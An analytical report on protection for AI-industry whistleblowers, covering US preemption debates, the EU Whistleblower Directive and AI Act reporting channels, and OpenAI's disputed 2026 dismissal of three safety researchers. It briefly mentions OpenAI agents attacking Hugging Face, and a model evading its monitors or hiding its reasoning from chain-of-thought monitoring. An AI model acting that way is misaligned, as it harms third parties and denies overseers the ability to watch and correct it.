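Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft law that would have overridden for three years state rules on how companies build AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

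The two representatives later put the rules for the most capable models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In its July version, section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect laws of general application, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

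California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 are general laws, so they should survive preemption, but they could be left with much less to protect. Ganz and Koch warned that an earlier proposed moratorium would remove insiders' ability to speak up, which goes too far because the general laws would still protect reports of other violations. If Congress cancelled California's duty to report incidents, however, a failure to report one would no longer violate a valid state law. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, so a strong federal reporting rule would preserve most of an employee's protection. If Congress cancelled the state duty without replacing it, she would have little to report.

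Section 1107.1 is more exposed because it applies only to AI developers. Its supporters could argue that a ban on retaliation is an employment rule and falls outside the three subjects in section 9(b). A company could answer that the anonymous channel and the notices are new transparency obligations. If the company won, covered employees would lose their right to report catastrophic dangers that break no law, and section 1102.5 would not replace it. The two sides could also dispute whether "new" obligations include those already in force when Congress acts.

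On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed to turn section 9(b) into "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they were more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had released only a summary. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. A floor would be much safer for employees, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. New York protects contractors and California bans certain contracts, so neither state's law is simply stronger than the other's.

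Technology companies reasonably object to inconsistent rules, since one incident-reporting deadline, for example, would be simpler than two. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued for requirements that companies can follow in all 50 states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The case for uniformity seems weaker for employee protection, because a company can comply with every state's rule by not punishing anyone who reports a danger.

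Preemption would also stop other states from trying something stronger. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI law in 2026 that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without opposition but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia told the December panel that he would bring his proposal back. He objected to a three-year federal freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI".

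## How European Union law ranks reports to the firm, the regulator and the public

The European Union already has the kind of legal floor that Trahan proposed for American states. Its *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum whistleblower protections that every member state must write into its own law and may exceed. An employee's protection depends mainly on whether she reports a breach of certain EU rules and on whom she tells. Her job title matters much less than it does under SB 53, and the directive sets no minimum number of deaths.

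A directive binds governments, not companies, so an engineer in Paris who loses her job has to sue under French law. If French law leaves out something the Directive requires, she can ask the court to interpret that law in line with the Directive, but she generally cannot enforce the Directive itself against a private employer.

### Who can report, and what

The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work. They include employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees and anyone working under a contractor or supplier. Former staff remain protected for reporting what they learned in the job. Job applicants are also protected, so a researcher who hears in an interview that a company skips legally required tests can report it.

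The Directive also forbids retaliation against "facilitators", who help someone to report, and against colleagues or relatives who could suffer at work as a result. It extends this protection to organisations that the person reporting owns or works for, which could matter a lot to third-party evaluators. If a researcher at a French evaluation firm tells a regulator that an AI company hid test results, the company may not punish the firm by cancelling its contract, because the Directive lists that as a form of retaliation. SB 53 would not protect the researcher or her firm.

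The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a covered breach. A breach can be an unlawful act, or one that defeats the purpose of the rules without breaking their wording. She may report a reasonable suspicion, an attempt to conceal a breach, or a breach that is "very likely" to happen. An engineer who sees that her company is about to release a model without a required safety assessment can report this before the release.

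### The order of reporting

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel that keeps the reporter's identity confidential, and must assign an impartial person to follow up. Governments must encourage people to use this channel first if the company can deal with the problem effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. But an employee who goes straight to the authorities is still fully protected. The law therefore ranks the firm and the regulator equally as places to report first, and ranks only disclosure to the public lower.

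| Whom she tells | When the Directive protects her | Time limits for a response |
|---|---|---|
| Her company | From the start | Acknowledgement in 7 days, then feedback within 3 months |
| A national authority | From the start, even if she has not told the company | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback within 3 months, or 6 in justified cases |
| An EU body | On the same terms as a national authority | None in the Directive |
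| The public | Only if she meets a condition in Article 15 | None |

Article 15 protects a public disclosure in any of three situations:

- She has reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
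- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

An employee who has reported only to her company, and heard nothing, does not meet the first condition. If she reports to the company and then to the regulator, she may wait six to nine months before she can rely on that condition. By then the company may have replaced the model she was worried about. She can shorten the wait by going straight to the regulator.

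The word "appropriate" does not settle what happens when a regulator investigates promptly but disagrees with the whistleblower. A court would have to decide whether the regulator's response was good enough, and she would have to publish before knowing the court's decision.

The second condition suits some AI risks well. If a company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model in breach of the law, nobody can recall them afterwards, so an employee has a good argument for going public at once. The third condition may be harder to meet if a regulator accepts anonymous reports, since the company can argue that the employee could have used that channel safely.

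### What happens to the contract

Under Article 21, someone who follows these rules has not broken any restriction on disclosing information, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Article 21(7) protects her from liability in lawsuits for breach of secrecy, disclosure of trade secrets, defamation and several other claims, and lets her rely on her report to ask the court to dismiss the case. This is close to the exception Mary Cafasso wanted from the American courts.

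The immunity in the EU Whistleblower Directive is broader than the American trade-secret immunity of 2016, because it covers contract claims and can protect an employee who publishes a trade secret if she meets one of the conditions in Article 15. The necessity test limits this protection, since an employee will rarely need to publish source code to show that her company broke the law.

Companies will still worry about how regulators handle their trade secrets. The Directive forbids authorities to use or disclose these secrets beyond what they need to follow up the report.

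An employee is also not liable for how she obtained the information she reports, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Copying a memo against company policy would normally be safe, but hacking into a manager's account would not. The ordinary law still applies to material she takes but does not need, so Cafasso would probably have faced legal trouble in Europe too for taking eleven gigabytes.

Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit the Directive's rights. This expressly includes arbitration agreements signed before a dispute. As under the British rule, a lifetime ban on criticism could still apply to remarks that are not protected disclosures.

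Governments must also penalise anyone who hinders a report or tries to. A regulator could argue that merely asking staff to sign a ban on reporting is an attempt to hinder them, as the SEC has argued under its own rule. The Directive does not settle that point, and each country decides how large the penalties are. National rules on classified information and legal privilege still apply, so an engineer who works on a military system may have much less protection.

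### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The Directive originally covered a list of EU laws that did not include the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them.

Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models had begun a year earlier, but the European Commission could enforce them only from that date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that, until then, insiders who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act had "no legal protection against retaliation".

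AIWI argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act, because it covered product-safety laws and the Act was one. I think the Commission had the better reading, because Article 87 would otherwise have had little purpose. The disagreement still matters to anyone who reported before August and suffers for it later, unless the conduct they reported also broke a law that the Directive already covered, such as a privacy law.

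The EU amended the AI Act just before that date, and the law firm Cooley reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Article 87 untouched and keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. It postpones the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, so employees cannot yet report breaches of those duties. It does not delay the duties on frontier models. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and staff will be able to report breaches of that ban.

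### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a reporting channel called the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* on 24 November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a provider of these models, or of other AI systems that the office supervises. These people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to Pingen (2026), *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

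A user can write anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the office ask her questions and report progress without learning who she is. Members of the public have a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but it requires a name and contact details.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes the safeguards in more detail. Three designated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The office has promised to acknowledge reports within seven days and give an update on the results within three months, or six at most. The Directive sets these time limits for national authorities, and the office accepted them voluntarily. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral source, but it acknowledged that it could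 not verify how the safeguards worked in practice.

The office also advises people on whether it is the right place to report their concern, and can assess a concern even if it turns out not to involve a violation. This help could be as useful as the formal protection. One insider told AIWI that they wanted a channel where they could "feel certain" that sharing information was authorised and appropriate.

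### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to things such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, companies should make clear who is responsible for managing the risks and give those people adequate resources, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

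Measure 8.3 of the Code asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Among the Code's examples, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, mentions leaders who set the right tone, staff with enough independence to assess risks without bias, and internal channels that people use and managers act on. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also cites the example of telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it readily available, for instance by publishing it.

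The Code's examples of a healthy culture also include not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. This goes further than the Directive in one respect, because it covers risks even when no rule has been broken. But the Code does not make this a separate promise to each worker. A company that dismissed someone could argue that its culture was healthy in other ways, and the worker could not sue under the Code.

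METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI's signature seems slightly inconsistent with its refusal to publish its whistleblowing policy, though it could argue that making the policy available to staff is enough.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. The Omnibus says such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory obeys the law. A signatory that skips a test the Code recommends therefore does not automatically break the Act, although the omission may be good evidence that it failed to assess a risk properly. An employee of a large developer in California can more easily point to a breach of law, because SB 53 makes it unlawful for the company to depart from its own published framework.

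Some of the Code's requirements are also too vague to help an employee much. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories must describe how they use a model, including to develop and evaluate other models, but that the Code doesn't specify what information about internal use they must give. If an engineer knows that a model now does much of the company's research, but the report to the AI Office mentions only "research assistance", she will find it hard to say whether that is a breach.

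### Dangers that break no EU rule

The Directive does not protect a warning about a danger that involves no breach of the rules it covers. Illinois and New York both protect some warnings of that kind. In practice, the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks narrows this gap. A company that sells a model in Europe while ignoring a known serious danger has probably broken the Act, even if nobody expects 50 deaths.

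The gap is wider for models that a company keeps for its own use, because the Act's duties mainly concern models placed on the EU market. An engineer who sees a purely internal model evade its monitoring may have to show that the company plans to sell the model, or that it affects a product on sale in Europe. Moral objections to lawful business, such as Sofia Liguori's objection to military contracts, are also outside the Directive.

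### What an employee in San Francisco gains

The AI Act applies to American companies that sell their models in Europe, and AIWI confirms that a California employee can use the AI Office's tool. Her report goes to a confidential recipient with technical expertise and the power to investigate her employer. However, AIWI says the Directive's protection from retaliation is for people whose contracts fall under EU law, so it does not cover her.

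American law does little to fill that gap. A breach of the AI Act is not enough by itself to bring a report under California's section 1102.5, and SB 53 does not cover reports to the AI Office. The 2016 trade-secret immunity does not mention foreign officials, so an engineer who sends a trade secret to EU officials may face a lawsuit that she would have avoided by sending it to California officials. If the same facts suggest a violation of SB 53, she would be safer reporting them to the California Attorney General and giving the AI Office only a description without technical secrets.

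She might still qualify for protection under securities law, but AIWI points out that she would have to report separately to the SEC. AIWI advises people to see a lawyer before they contact either body.

She may gain more from having colleagues in Europe. An engineer in a company's Dublin office who learns of the same test results through her own work can report them with the Directive's protection, even if American staff ran the tests. The company could respond by sharing less with its European staff, but that would be awkward for teams that work together every day. Google DeepMind's staff in London are outside the EU and have to rely on British law.

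### How well the Directive works

EU governments had until 17 December 2021 to pass laws implementing the Directive, and many missed the deadline. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay, and fined four other countries smaller amounts. The Commission's first report on implementation, in July 2024, found that every member state had by then adopted the main provisions, but that several had done so badly. The weak points included the exemptions from liability, which an employee with a strict confidentiality agreement needs.

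It is much harder to find out whether the laws protect people's careers. Where the figures are available centrally, governments must send the Commission annual statistics on the reports that authorities receive, the investigations that follow and the money recovered. They do not have to count dismissals. If a country has few reports, its companies could be obeying the law or its employees could be afraid to report, and it would be impossible to tell which from these statistics. There is even less evidence for AI, because by the start of December 2026 Article 87 had been in force for only four months and there was no known court ruling on it.

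## Whether a dismissal for breach of policy can be told from retaliation

Courts that hear retaliation cases, in Europe or America, usually have to decide why a company dismissed someone. A company that wants to punish a protected report is unlikely to admit it, and an employee dismissed for real carelessness may also have recently complained about safety. In either case, the company will cite its confidentiality rules and the employee will point to her warning. OpenAI and three of its former researchers have been arguing about this since October 2026.

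### The three researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to The Free Press Journal, Korbak was on the safety team, and Wang and Balesni worked on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang had all campaigned to keep AI systems easy to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, called a chain of thought, which people can read for signs that a model is misbehaving. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to do this. Wang was a co-author. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

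Korbak's job brought him into regular contact with outsiders. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let METR's staff work in its offices for six days to investigate. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, joined them under contract to METR. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the group. He says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the encrypted messaging app Signal. He had complained inside the company that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

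Balesni dealt with Greenblatt for a different reason. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed designs for new models that would reason for longer and write down fewer of their steps. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. This account comes from the Wall Street Journal's longest report on the case, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

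### The investigation

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. California generally forbids employers to ask for an employee's private messages, except those reasonably relevant to an investigation of misconduct.

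The security officers saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

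They give different accounts of what they were told in those meetings. Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but was given no detail of what he had said or when. In the post, which The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

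### What OpenAI says it found

OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes a later phrase, "pattern of misconduct". A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

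OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or said who received it. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that Bloomberg reported some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The Journal reported that the company suspected a leak about the internal designs of its models. Either kind of information could be a valuable trade secret.

Both sides agree that OpenAI had appointed Korbak to work with METR, that some of the contact with Greenblatt took place on Signal, and that Wang had access to an inbox she no longer needed. All three had openly raised concerns about safety. The public has seen no evidence that any of them passed on a secret, and no message or document in which anyone at OpenAI proposed dismissing them for their views. Korbak believes that his warnings about monitoring were the real reason for his dismissal, but he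 infers this from the timing and the lack of a better explanation.

### The open letter and what followed

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do things that had been a normal part of the job until the week before. They said that the company had been developing its internal policies as it went along during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak believed he was acting within them. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that board members and top executives knew about and had discussed their outside contacts.

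The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to let its researchers keep talking to others in the safety field, but it did not ask for reinstatement.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. They said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but did not say what it was. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said they would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They also agreed that the industry had to keep its models monitorable. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observed that OpenAI would have said it supported the letter's recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them.

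The researchers' most specific prediction was that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR. That has not happened, and in November OpenAI named METR among its four outside assessors. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It has since hired Greenblatt, and METR and Redwood told the Journal that they take confidentiality seriously.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told Common Dreams on 1 October that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin,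 2026). These are the right questions, but Democrats were in the minority and a letter from individual members cannot compel an answer. A court could find out much more, but none of the three is known to have sued.

### How a court decides why someone lost her job

A judge would first ask what the employee reported, whether the law protects that kind of report, and whether it went to someone the law lists. If the report went to anyone else, the judge would not need to ask whether it led to the dismissal, at least under the whistleblower statutes.

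For an employee who passes those tests, section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code sets out two steps:

1. The employee must show that her protected report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal.
2. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

"Clear and convincing" is a much heavier burden than "probably". SB 53 uses the same two steps for covered employees who report catastrophic risks.

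Before 2022 many courts used a different test, borrowed from discrimination law, which required the employee to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) ended the use of that test for claims under section 1102.5. Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in hardware stores. He said that his supervisor told him to mix slow-selling paint in colours nobody had ordered, so that the store would have to discount it and PPG would not have to buy it back. He reported this twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG told the supervisor to stop but still had him assess Lawson, and later dismissed Lawson for poor sales. A federal trial judge ruled against Lawson because he had not shown that the sales figures were a pretext, but the California Supreme Court held that he did not have to show this.

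An employee can therefore win even if she broke a rule. Suppose an engineer tells her manager that the company has failed to report an incident, and a month later the security team finds that she sent a work file to her private email. The company dismisses her. If the manager's messages show that her report prompted the search, she has probably passed the first step. The company would then need something like a record of dismissing other people who had sent similar files and had never complained. If it usually only warned such people, it would probably lose.

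Since 2024 California has also presumed retaliation under section 1102.5 if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report. The employer can rebut the presumption, but the employee no longer needs an incriminating message to make an initial case.

Federal securities law uses a similar test. Trevor Murray, an analyst at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant research that the law required to be independent. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, citing its financial difficulties. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that an employee suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not have to prove that the employer wanted to retaliate, only that the employee's report contributed to the decision. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.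 Grassley's AI whistleblower bill would work the same way.

Murray's case also shows that "contributing" is hard to define. In 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury that a report counted if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The court thought this test was too easy to meet, since a report might tend to affect a decision without affecting it.

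The EU Whistleblower Directive places a lighter burden of proof on the employee. Once she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on justified grounds.

### Disclosures to an outside evaluator

Most of the public argument has been about what the three researchers told METR and Greenblatt, which is legally the weakest part of their position. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He had no firm view on whether OpenAI had acted properly, because he did not know what they had shared.

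Section 1102.5 protects reports to an employee with authority to investigate, and METR's staff were not OpenAI's employees. Korbak could argue that METR was still different from an ordinary outsider, because OpenAI had invited it to investigate and told him to help. He might also argue that anything he told METR was an indirect report to OpenAI's leaders, who would read METR's findings. No court is known to have accepted that argument for an AI evaluator.

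The section also forbids an employer to retaliate against someone because it believes she "may disclose" information to a protected recipient. This could matter when an evaluator is working on site. Suppose executives feared that an engineer would tell METR about a violation and then tell the Attorney General. If they dismissed her to keep her from telling the Attorney General, she might have a claim even though the law did not protect what she told METR. California's Attorney General was investigating OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents at the time of the dismissals and subpoenaed the company that week, but nothing public suggests that OpenAI dismissed the three for this reason.

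Their internal complaints are more promising as grounds for a retaliation claim. Korbak says he warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and Balesni took his proposal to an executive and a board member. If the law protected those reports, the researchers would have to show that the reports contributed to their dismissals, but not that the law also protected the Signal chats. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them for the chats or the inbox alone.

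Whether the internal reports qualified depends on their content. A researcher who argues that a new model design is unwise has not reported a violation of law. Section 1102.5 might apply if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking its published safety framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a safety researcher who is a covered employee could also qualify by reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A general worry that future models will be harder to monitor may not be specific enough, but a report that one model had already evaded its monitors might be. The public accounts don't include enough of the reports' wording to tell which kind they were.

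Wang might have a claim that does not depend on any report. California forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities or punishing them for following a political cause. She and more than a thousand other people had signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. She would still have to show that OpenAI dismissed her for signing it, which would be difficult because Altman had also endorsed pacing.

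The evidence on causation is mixed. The executive in Mary Cafasso's case claimed to be unaware of her inquiries, but OpenAI could not easily claim that it was unaware of the researchers' views. It dismissed all three at about the same time, although its complaint about Wang's emails was quite different from its complaint about the Signal chats. The three say the company put nothing in writing. Judges often treat a changing explanation as a sign that the original was not the true one, but OpenAI's later public statements have added to its first without contradicting it.

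In its favour, OpenAI had tolerated a lot of public criticism. Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. If other employees who spoke as bluntly kept their jobs, that supports the company's claim that it had another reason for dismissal.

The best evidence could be how OpenAI treated the other people whom security called in during the leak investigation. If some of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders but kept their jobs, and had never criticised the company, a court would want to know why they were not dismissed. If OpenAI dismissed everyone who had used such messages, whatever they thought about safety, the claim of retaliation would look much weaker.

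A lawsuit would let the researchers demand the investigators' notes and the messages between the people who decided to dismiss them. Even without suing, former employees in California can inspect the personnel records a company keeps about their performance or any grievance concerning them. OpenAI might argue that its leak investigation falls outside this right. It could not justify the dismissals with misconduct it discovered only afterwards, although such evidence could reduce what the researchers recovered.

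### Two earlier dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that the company fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for "allegedly leaking information".

*OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises the account Aschenbrenner later gave in a podcast interview. He had written a memo saying that the company was not protecting its model weights and research secrets well enough against foreign spies, especially Chinese ones. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to the board, and HR gave him an official warning for doing so. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier, after removing confidential details. When he asked what was confidential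 in it, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which the company had already discussed publicly. The company also said he had not been forthcoming with its investigators.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning. If a court believed that, he would pass the first step of the California test, and OpenAI would find the second very hard to meet. But the company told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. It did not publish the records of its investigation.

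Even if his account is accurate, the law at the time might not have helped him, because weak security is not always illegal. He would be in a better position now that SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish. A similar memo today might disclose a violation.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She was worried about harm to users, and doubted that the company could keep the material away from teenagers or reliably block content involving child exploitation. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination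 allegation "absolutely false".

| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Beiermeister, January 2026 | Balesni, Korbak and Wang, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern raised inside OpenAI | Weak protection against espionage | Launch of an adult mode | Models that are harder to monitor; METR's access |
| OpenAI's stated reason | Leaking information | Sex discrimination | Mishandling sensitive information |
| Employee's account | The document was harmless and the memo decided the matter | The allegation is false | They shared no secrets, and their outside contacts were part of their work |
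| Evidence that could help to settle it | Records of the dismissal meeting | The colleague's complaint and witnesses | The investigation file and the treatment of others who were investigated |

Beiermeister's case would be easier to investigate than the others in one respect, because a court could hear from the colleague and from people who worked with them both without anyone having to reveal how a model works. In the leak cases, OpenAI can say that explaining the offence would mean repeating the secret. A judge can read the material in private, but journalists and the remaining staff have to decide whom to believe without seeing it.

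Former employees have noticed the resemblance between these cases. One of them, Girish Sastry, accused OpenAI of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Several disputed dismissals justify closer scrutiny, and a court might admit evidence about earlier ones if the same managers handled them in the same way. But large companies dismiss many people, and reporters take more interest in those who spoke about safety. The cases that reach the press therefore can't show that OpenAI dismisses critics more often than other staff.

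### Why companies say they need discipline

A confidentiality agreement offers little protection if an employee can break it without losing her job. Competitors may already have copied what they learned by the time a company has sued, whereas dismissal is quick and other employees hear about it. Espionage is also a real threat. A Saudi national was arrested on suspicion of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms weeks before the dispute became public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

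The argument applies especially to disappearing messages. If an employee discusses sensitive work with an outsider in messages that delete themselves, the company cannot check whether she kept its secrets, and she cannot prove that she did. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are considered basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and they do protect people whose phones are stolen or hacked. But a company could reasonably insist that official business with an auditor take place where both sides keep a record.

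Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, made a broader version of the case in 2024 when he criticised the "right to warn" letter. He said that AI companies had let their staff talk freely about catastrophic risk as long as they did not reveal confidential information, and that companies would stop trusting safety researchers who claimed a right to decide for themselves when to break that rule. An executive worried about this might stop inviting safety staff to meetings about new model designs, where they would be most useful.

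This is a good argument for punishing someone who gives away a secret. It does not explain how a company should treat an employee who used the wrong app to talk to an approved evaluator about the subject of the evaluation. OpenAI says more than this happened. If so, it could have told the three privately what they had done, but they say it never did so in writing.

### Why critics say the rules are too broad

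A policy against mishandling sensitive information can cover nearly everything a safety researcher knows. If she discusses a failed test with METR, she has handled sensitive information. If she describes a published result to a friend at another company, someone may say her emphasis revealed an internal priority. Most of these conversations are useful and managers ignore them, so many employees could have broken the policy at some point. A manager who wants to remove one of them then only needs to search her messages for a breach.

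Aschenbrenner described his own investigation in roughly those terms. The October dismissals raise a related problem, because an employee may not know whether the company has started to enforce a rule it used to ignore. In their letter, the three said they had followed the working norms "of the time". A contract's written terms matter more to a judge than such norms, but a company that tolerated a practice for months will struggle to show that it would have dismissed someone for it regardless of what else she had said.

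Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. This account is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, and OpenAI's current staff have said little in public either way. Still, one would expect such fear in people who have watched three colleagues leave and have not learned which conduct to avoid. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". That could undermine evaluations that depend on interviews, even if OpenAI was right about all three colleagues.

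### Rules agreed in advance

The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess" what is allowed. The company's Raising Concerns Policy has rules for outside authorities and the media, but an evaluator working in OpenAI's offices is neither.

In October, Anthropic announced a more definite arrangement with METR. METR's staff get much the same access as employees, including office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff should share information with them unless it falls into an excluded category, such as model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak. An engineer who is unsure can check the list of excluded categories instead of asking permission for each conversation.

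But that exclusion would be awkward for someone with Balesni's concern. He thought certain architectures would make models harder to monitor, and it is hard to explain why without describing them. A better rule would let staff tell an evaluator about the effect of a design without revealing how it works. For example, an engineer could say that the new model writes down a tenth as much of its reasoning and that monitors miss more of its misbehaviour. If the evaluator needed to know more, the company could clear one or two named people to see the design.

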